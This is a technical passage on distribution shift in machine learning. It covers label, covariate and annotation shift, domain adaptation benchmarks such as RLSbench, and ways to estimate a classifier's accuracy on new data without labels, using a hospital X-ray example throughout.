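1. Pool the labeled images from both months.
2. Predict the reading from the image, and predict the month from the image.
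3. Check whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated.

If radiologists now find pneumonia more often in the same kinds of image, January's readings will tend to be higher than predicted, and the errors will be correlated. The test is valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true probabilities shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 images, this roughly means that both estimates should typically be off by well under 10 percentage points. The test can miss a change that raises the chance of a positive reading for some images and lowers it for others, because the correlations may cancel.

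### Which part of the distribution shifts in practice

Studies with target labels can measure how badly the assumptions fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, did this for tables of census and traffic data. They split each drop in accuracy into a part due to p(x) and a part due to p(y|x), using a method that compares the two populations where they overlap. It defines a shared distribution of inputs,

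s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only where both populations have data. The loss then changes in three steps: from source inputs to shared inputs with source labels, from source labels to target labels on the shared inputs, and from shared inputs to target inputs with target labels. The middle step measures the change in p(y|x), and the other two measure the change in p(x).

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Part due to p(y\|x) |
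|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| High income | California, South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
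| High income | Mostly young, mostly older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues selected 169 pairs of populations in which performance dropped by more than 8 points. In 87 percent of these pairs, changes in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop. Pairs selected for large drops are not typical of all shifts, but they are the cases in which a correction matters most. In most of them, importance weights for covariate shift would have left more than half of the drop uncorrected.

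A change in p(y|x) often means x lacks a relevant variable. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well a person speaks English, the drop in performance between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

A different remedy, based on causal reasoning, is to predict the label only from its causes, because the mechanism by which they produce it should be stable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used existing research to pick features that almost certainly influence the label. For diabetes, these were education, past smoking, sex and marital status, 4 of the 25 available features. They also formed a broader group of arguably causal features, such as obesity, which diabetes and its treatment can also affect.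 They trained about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domain, up to error bars. Their accuracy also dropped significantly less than that of the causal models in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks with features that the label affects, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data rarely returned any.

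The causal models had little information to predict from, and in 7 tasks they essentially always predicted the more common label. Nastl and Hardt also stress that their results do not contradict the theory, which assumes that the data include every direct cause. Its guarantee is for the worst case over arbitrarily large changes in the inputs, and the shifts in these datasets may be mild. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relationship between the label and several of the supposedly causal features changed across domains, and that Nastl and Hardt did not check for this before selecting the features. On that reading, the assumptions of causal generalization failed in the study, so its results do not show that causal predictors fail when those assumptions hold.

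On either reading, knowing that a feature is a cause is not enough to conclude that p(y|x) is stable. The English example also suggests why more features can help. A feature that does not cause the label may still carry information about an unrecorded cause.

The size of the measured shift may help in estimating the unmeasured shift. If the only differences between two study sites are many small, random ones in who takes part, every average tends to move by a similar fraction of its own standard deviation. So if the recorded variables have typically moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, the part of the outcome that they do not explain has probably moved by about as much. Comparisons across study sites fit this pattern when both shifts are measured in standard deviations, even where adjusting for the recorded variables does not remove the difference in results. The hospital could use the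 same reasoning to choose a plausible violation size for an ordinary month, but not for a new scanner or guideline, which can change one thing a great deal and leave everything else unchanged.

### Labels on images

Liu and colleagues expect changes in p(y|x) to be rarer for images, because an image usually contains most of what is needed to label it and people assign the labels by looking at it. This reasoning applies when the label for an X-ray is a radiologist's reading, but not when it is a laboratory result, which may depend on things the X-ray does not show.

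*A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a thesis on grading arthritis from hip X-rays, distinguishes a patient's true state from the label that someone assigns. *Annotation shift* means that the same true state gets different labels in different places, for instance because one clinic grades borderline cases more severely. A change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given the image, does not prove annotation shift, because a new scanner that makes the same joint look worse can also cause such a change, even if the grading policy stays the same.

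The thesis combines three checks. The first uses a classifier to tell the two clinics' images apart, the second compares how often each clinic assigns each grade, and the third uses a model trained at each clinic to predict the other's labels. If one clinic grades more severely, its model will tend to grade too high at the other clinic, while the other clinic's model will tend to grade too low. Ianatchkova reports that annotation shift produced different patterns of error from other shifts, both in synthetic data and on X-rays. But a model trained where a disease is common may also predict it too often elsewhere, so the direction of the errors is weak evidence by itself. The second and third checks need labels from both clinics.

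### How much a small labeled sample settles

In the example where label shift gives 16 percent and the truth is 20, the hospital can find the error by giving laboratory tests to a random sample of January's patients. Suppose it has so many unlabeled images that the 16 percent has almost no sampling error. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5 percent significance level. The required number of tests is

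n = ((1.96 √(0.16 × 0.84) + 0.84 √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.04)² ≈ 700.

With 100 tests, the chance would be only about one in five. With 700 tests, the hospital hardly needs the label shift estimate, because it can estimate the share of positive patients from the tests alone with a standard error of 1.5 points.

Checking the part of the assumption that failed takes fewer tests. The classifier's sensitivity fell from 90 to 74 percent, and by the same kind of calculation, about 36 positive patients are enough to detect the drop. If a fifth of patients are positive, finding that many takes about 180 random tests. These would show that the old sensitivity no longer applies, but they would give only a rough estimate of the new one, with a standard error of about 7 points.

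From the same 180 tests, the hospital can estimate the share of positive patients with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. It can reduce this to about 2.4 by combining the tests with the classifier's predictions on all of January's images, as in the random checks of AI agents.

Choosing which images to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the images that a source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images was enough to approximate the target accuracy well. But because this method selects unusual images, accuracy on them is a biased estimate of target accuracy and serves only as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues look for the group in which p(y|x) has changed most. They fit one model to the source and one to the target, then use a small decision tree to describe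 where the two disagree. Between California and Puerto Rico, one such group was college-educated women over 30 who worked full time in fields such as management, finance and law. Collecting more data on such a group can help repair the model, but finding the group requires target labels, and Liu and colleagues had 4,000.

Checking still takes many tests when a disease is rare. In an ordinary month, when 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, finding 36 cases by random testing would take about 36,000 tests. Testing only the patients that the classifier flags would find cases much faster, but it would not show how many cases the classifier misses.

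## Methods that work without an identification proof

Checking the assumptions requires target labels, and researchers who had them often found the assumptions violated. One response is to choose methods by their results instead. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that restrictions chosen before seeing the new data "seem unlikely to be fruitful", because real shifts vary so much and it is hard or impossible to tell how badly real data violate those restrictions. Researchers who choose by results collect many pairs of datasets that differ in natural ways, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. They hide the target labels, run every method on every pair, and recommend whichever predicts best.

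### Three kinds of adaptation method

*Domain-adversarial training* tries to make source and target look alike to the classifier. One part of a network turns each image into a list of features, and a second part predicts the label from them. A third part, the discriminator, guesses whether the features came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features so that the label predictions succeed on the source and the discriminator fails. The motivation is a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the target error by the sum of three terms (plus sampling error):

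1. the source error,
2. a measure of how well simple classifiers can tell source features from target features, and
3. the lowest total error on source and target that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve.

Training reduces the first two terms. Nobody can compute the third without target labels.

*Self-training* trains the network on target images, using its own predictions as labels. Methods such as FixMatch also train it to make the same prediction for differently altered copies of an image.

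*Test-time adaptation* adjusts only a few of the network's parameters using the target images. One version, BN-adapt, recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to standardize its features. Another, TENT, makes the network's predictions more confident.

These methods can depend on an unstated assumption about class shares. Suppose a feature averages 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. Half of the source patients are sick, so the overall average is 0.5. The network flags everyone above the average and misclassifies 2.3 percent of patients. If only 20 percent of target patients are sick, the average falls to 0.2. The error rate would stay at 2.3 percent without adaptation, but BN-adapt moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the error rate to 17 percent.

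### Why matching features can fail

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed that a low source error and perfectly matched features do not guarantee a low target error. In their example, the input is a single number, uniform between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The label is 1 for source inputs above −1/2 and for target inputs below 3/2, so a classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on both domains.

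Now let the feature be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Its distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so the two match exactly. But inputs with label 1 now have feature values in the upper half of that range in the source and in the lower half in the target. Every classifier built on this feature therefore has source and target error rates that add up to 100 percent, so reducing one increases the other. The third term of the theorem has gone from 0 to 1, and we can't detect this change from the unlabeled data.

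In this example, half of the inputs have label 1 in both the source and the target, so the failure depends on an unlucky choice of features. If the class shares differ, failure is unavoidable. With perfectly matched features, the classifier flags the same share of patients in the source and the target, and its error rate in each is at least the difference between that share and the share who are sick. So if 50 percent of source patients and 20 percent of target patients are sick, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, and a classifier that is perfect on the source must be wrong about at least 30 percent of target patients.

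The general theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers imperfect matches:

(source error) + (target error) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the two sets of class shares and d_Z is the distance between the two feature distributions, both measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The theorem applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. Its bound is far from tight, at only 3.7 percentage points in the example where the true minimum is 30. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a similar bound for any number of classes.

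In experiments with three digit datasets, domain-adversarial training improved target accuracy in fewer than ten iterations. Target accuracy then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

Matching can do harm for other reasons. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which a network trained only on the source does better. It argues that matching is too strict a requirement when source and target partly overlap, and that it can remove information needed to predict the label.

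### RLSbench

Most benchmarks for these methods had little or no change in class shares, so they could not reveal this weakness. Garg and colleagues built *RLSbench* to vary the shares on top of natural changes in p(x|y). It has 56 source-target pairs drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with tasks such as recognizing objects in sketches, finding tumors in tissue from different hospitals and predicting hospital readmissions.

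The researchers left each source unchanged and resampled the target to change its class shares. They drew the new shares from a Dirichlet distribution centered on the original ones, with a parameter α of 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, where smaller values tend to produce larger changes. With two equally common classes, each new share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5. Including the original shares, the researchers tested five settings with two random seeds each, for a total of 560 pairs.

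They tested 13 adaptation methods and trained more than 30,000 models, using only held-out source data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Many earlier papers had used target labels for this, which a real user would not have. Stopping instead at the point with the best target accuracy changed the results by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data.

When class shares changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often did better than a network trained only on the source. At α = 1 and α = 0.5, all of them got worse. Under the most severe changes, every method except Noisy Student, a form of self-training, did worse than the source-only network. The problem therefore extended beyond domain-adversarial training, the only kind of method that the theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers.

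Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, predict the labels of the target examples and resample them so that the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Run the adaptation method on the balanced data.
4. After training, estimate the target's class shares with a label shift method such as RLLS, and adjust the classifier's predictions to these shares.

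When class shares changed a lot, the corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the shares had not changed, the corrections changed accuracy by less than half a point. The corrected methods also did much better than three methods designed for this kind of shift, two of which were domain-adversarial methods with importance weights. Those three often failed to beat the source-only network.

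The best method depended on the type of data. FixMatch with both corrections had the highest average accuracy on images, a domain-adversarial method with both corrections did best on tabular data, and the source-only network with adjusted predictions did best on text.

### Why a correction can help when its assumption is false

The last step assumes label shift, which the benchmark violates by design. A biased estimate can still be useful if it is closer to the truth than assuming that the shares have not changed. In the earlier example with a raised false positive rate, the better classifier gave an estimate of 25 percent sick patients, when the true share was 20 percent. If half of the source patients were sick, using a classifier without correction amounts to assuming 50 percent, which is much further off. But the weaker classifier gave an estimate of 60 percent, so correcting with it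 would be worse than not correcting at all.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. Adjusting the predictions helped most when the shares had changed a lot, and it slightly hurt some methods when the shares had changed little.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet explain these results. They write that "we lack a rigorous characterization of the sense in which those shifts arise", referring to the natural changes in p(x|y) in popular benchmarks. They also call for a mathematical account of how label shift estimators behave when the label shift assumption fails. Lecestre's bound for maximum likelihood provides part of that account, but it takes as given the size of the violation, which *RLSbench* does not measure.

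Controlled experiments can vary how strongly the label shift assumption is violated. In *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of maximum likelihood label shift estimation that penalizes overconfident predictions during training. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simulated changes in class shares. To violate the assumption, they slightly blurred images and changed their brightness by up to 10 percent, with a probability of 30 percent. In a stronger version, the probability was 50 percent and the brightness changed by up to 20 percent.

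Across 100 trials per setting, Wu and colleagues' method estimated the class weights more accurately than standard maximum likelihood, including in the tests with altered images. This is encouraging, but mild blur affects every class in much the same way, unlike a violation such as a new treatment that changes how sick patients' X-rays look. The researchers say further study is needed on how well such tests match real data.

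### Large pretrained vision models

Most of the networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. A model already trained on a huge and varied collection of images may need less adaptation. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) compares unsupervised domain adaptation with fine-tuning a pretrained model on only the source labels, for the task of labeling every pixel in an image. Its source-only version did better than Rein, the previous best method for training without target data.

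Pretrained models can also improve existing adaptation methods. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses two of them, DINO and SAM, to align features and clean up predicted labels when a network trained on video game scenes has to label real streets. Every method tested improved, but those that were already strong improved less.

Adaptation still improves accuracy in image classification. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) adapts a network trained on the source with the help of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The adapted network was more accurate than CLIP alone on all tasks, and it did 6.2 percent better than a simple average of CLIP's and the source network's predictions.

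Models like CLIP make the standard assumptions harder to apply. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) argues that CLIP's training data are so varied that they may effectively cover the target. That would make covariate shift less of a problem, so the method focuses on class shares, which it estimates by expectation–maximization as images arrive. This argument assumes overlap, but the paper treats the source distribution as unknown, so a user can't check that assumption or measure the source error rates that the confusion-matrix method requires.

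### Average thresholded confidence

Even if the hospital doesn't adapt its classifier, it would like to know how accurate the classifier is in January. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that identifying this accuracy is no easier than identifying the best possible classifier. If f can be any classifier, its target accuracy is identified only if the assumptions determine q(y|x).

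In the cough example, a rule that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone who coughs is correct for 94.3 percent of January's patients under label shift and 91.4 percent under covariate shift, although the observable data are the same.

Their practical method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), works as follows:

1. Calculate the classifier's error rate on held-out source images.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of source images below it equals that error rate.
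3. Report the share of target images below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of source images and 10 percent have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18 percent of January's images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 82 percent. A variant uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities instead of the highest one.

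With calibrated networks, the entropy version was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and by 4.9 points on artificially corrupted ImageNet images. It did much worse when the target contained new kinds of object within the known classes, for example if the class "dog" covered different breeds in training and in use. On one such dataset its average error was 18.3 points, and the competing methods were off by even more.

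Garg and colleagues also analyze a simple model in which inputs have one reliable feature and one that only happens to correlate with the label. ATC is consistent when the shift changes only the strength of that correlation. If the reliable feature's range shrinks as well, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A second approach compares many networks. On many benchmarks, plotting each network's target accuracy against its source accuracy on a suitable scale gives points close to a straight line. This line would predict the target accuracy of any other network, but fitting it requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that these labels may be unnecessary. They measured agreement, which is how often two networks give the same answer, on both source and target images. When the accuracies lie on a line, plotting target agreement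 against source agreement for pairs of networks gives nearly the same line.

The suitable scale is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The rule is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where a and b come from the agreement between networks. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, agreement gives a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 95 percent source accuracy should then have 88.6 percent target accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9 percent.

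A refined version also uses the target agreement of the network being studied. The table compares the refined version's average error with ATC's. R² measures how well a line fits the agreement points and equals 1 for a perfect fit.

| Target | R² for agreement | Error of agreement method (points) | Error of ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
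| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumor tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

A poor fit of the agreement line, which can be detected without labels, warns that the method may be inaccurate. The fit was poor for the wildlife and tumor images, where the method also did worst. But a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For CIFAR-10.2 the fit was almost perfect, yet the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines differed significantly, and the error was 3.9 points.

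The match between the two lines seems specific to neural networks, since Baek and colleagues did not find it in other models, such as random forests. It also depends on how the networks differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they agreed too often on the target, which made them look more accurate than they were. Starting each copy with a different random final layer largely fixed this. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the average relative error from about 36 to 15 percent.

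### A bound based on disagreement

The hospital may care more about never being too optimistic than about the average error of an estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg's method gives an upper limit on the target error. It trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the hospital's classifier on source images and disagree with it on target images. The *disagreement discrepancy* Δ is the two classifiers' rate of disagreement on target images minus their rate on source images.

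If the critic were always right, the target error would be exactly the source error plus Δ. The method assumes that the true labels produce a discrepancy no larger than that of the best critic it finds. With n source images, m target images and an allowed failure probability δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)).

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 percent of source images and 27 percent of target images. With 10,000 images from each and δ = 0.01, the limit on target error is 10 (source error) + 25 (difference in disagreement) + 3.4 (sampling error), or 38.4 percent.

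The critic must be simple for the limit to be informative, because an unrestricted one could disagree on every target image that looks unlike the source. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, applied either to the network's features or to its final scores for each class. They tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points and, in brackets, how often the true error stayed at or below the predicted one:

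| Method | Ordinary networks | Domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 (12%) | 10.8 (2%) |
| ATC | 6.7 (30%) | 8.4 (18%) |
| Disagreement bound, features | 28.1 (100%) | 19.2 (100%) |
| Disagreement bound, class scores | 15.0 (99%) | 9.4 (75%) |
| The same without the sampling margin | 8.3 (76%) | 6.4 (42%) |

ATC was closer to the true error on average but too optimistic in 70 percent of the cases with ordinary networks. The bound based on class scores was almost never too optimistic for those networks, though it overstated the error by about 15 points. It did less well with domain-adversarial networks, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. Those networks learn features that make source and target hard to tell apart, so a critic cannot easily agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data, even if the true labels do.

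The method trains its critic with a smooth substitute for disagreement, because disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity that gradient descent cannot optimize. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, that the critic that scores best on this substitute need not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data.

A short calculation from their formulas shows that training the critic on the substitute can make the limit too low. The true discrepancy is largest when the critic disagrees on every image that is more common in the target than in the source. With k classes, an unrestricted critic trained on the substitute disagrees only where the ratio of target to source probability exceeds 2(k − 1)/k, which is 1 for two classes but 1.8 for ten. Suppose one kind of image makes up 40 percent of the source and 60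 percent of the target, a ratio of 1.5. The best critic would disagree only on those images, for a discrepancy of 20 percentage points. With ten classes, the critic trained on the substitute would find no discrepancy, and the limit would be 20 points too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a substitute without this flaw. In almost 80 percent of their tests, it found a larger discrepancy than earlier substitutes did, and its advantage was clearest on adversarially chosen target data.

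### What these rules assume about natural shifts

No test that uses only source data and unlabeled target images can detect a new labeling guideline, and that includes these three rules. When the rules work, they do so because natural shifts tend to have some regularity that the rules rely on.

ATC's estimate is correct exactly when, in the target, the network misclassifies as many images above the confidence threshold as it classifies correctly below it. ATC chooses the threshold so that this holds in the source. It can fail in the target when new kinds of object appear, because the network may confidently misclassify a breed of dog it has never seen.

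The agreement method works only if networks' mistakes overlap on target data about as much as their behavior on source data suggests. Suppose two networks are each right on 80 percent of target images in a two-class problem. They agree on 68 percent of images if their mistakes are independent and on all of them if they make the same mistakes. More shared mistakes would therefore raise the method's accuracy estimate even though the networks' accuracy is unchanged. Researchers do not yet know why the overlap follows such a regular pattern in so many datasets.

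The disagreement bound assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than a simple critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this by arguing that labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the source implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule. By this argument, the earlier example in which every January label is reversed is implausible, unless a simple critic can reverse them too. But they also point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so although their argument makes it plausible, the hospital has no separate fact to check.

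### Proofs against benchmark averages

A proof covers every pair of distributions that satisfies its assumptions, including pairs no one has collected. A benchmark average carries over to a new hospital only if the hospital's shift resembles those in the benchmark. The 560 pairs in *RLSbench* also come from only 14 datasets, so they amount to fewer than 560 independent examples. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make the competing accuracy estimates more cautious by tuning a correction on all datasets but one. On the remaining dataset, the corrected estimates came close to the desired reliability but did not reach it.

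Theory can also show which experiments to run. Benchmarks kept class proportions nearly constant for years, so they could not have revealed that matching features across domains fails when those proportions change. Zhao and colleagues identified the cause in a proof, and the adjustment that helped in *RLSbench* came from work on label shift.

Identification proofs leave out much of what decides whether a method works. A benchmark tests the whole procedure, including whether the network trains well and how its errors interact with a violated assumption. For example, a label shift correction can be worth using even when the label shift assumption is false, which does not follow from the identification proofs. Even so, Garg and colleagues advise practitioners to "take performance on any benchmark with a grain of salt", because the benchmark may not represent their application.

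If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time, about 1,600 random target labels would estimate its accuracy as precisely as ATC did on the new ImageNet photographs. Matching ATC would take about 43 labels on the corrupted images and about 3 on the worst dataset with new kinds of object. The hospital cannot be sure from unlabeled images which of these cases is closest to its own, but a hundred random laboratory tests would estimate accuracy with a standard error of 4 points in all of them.
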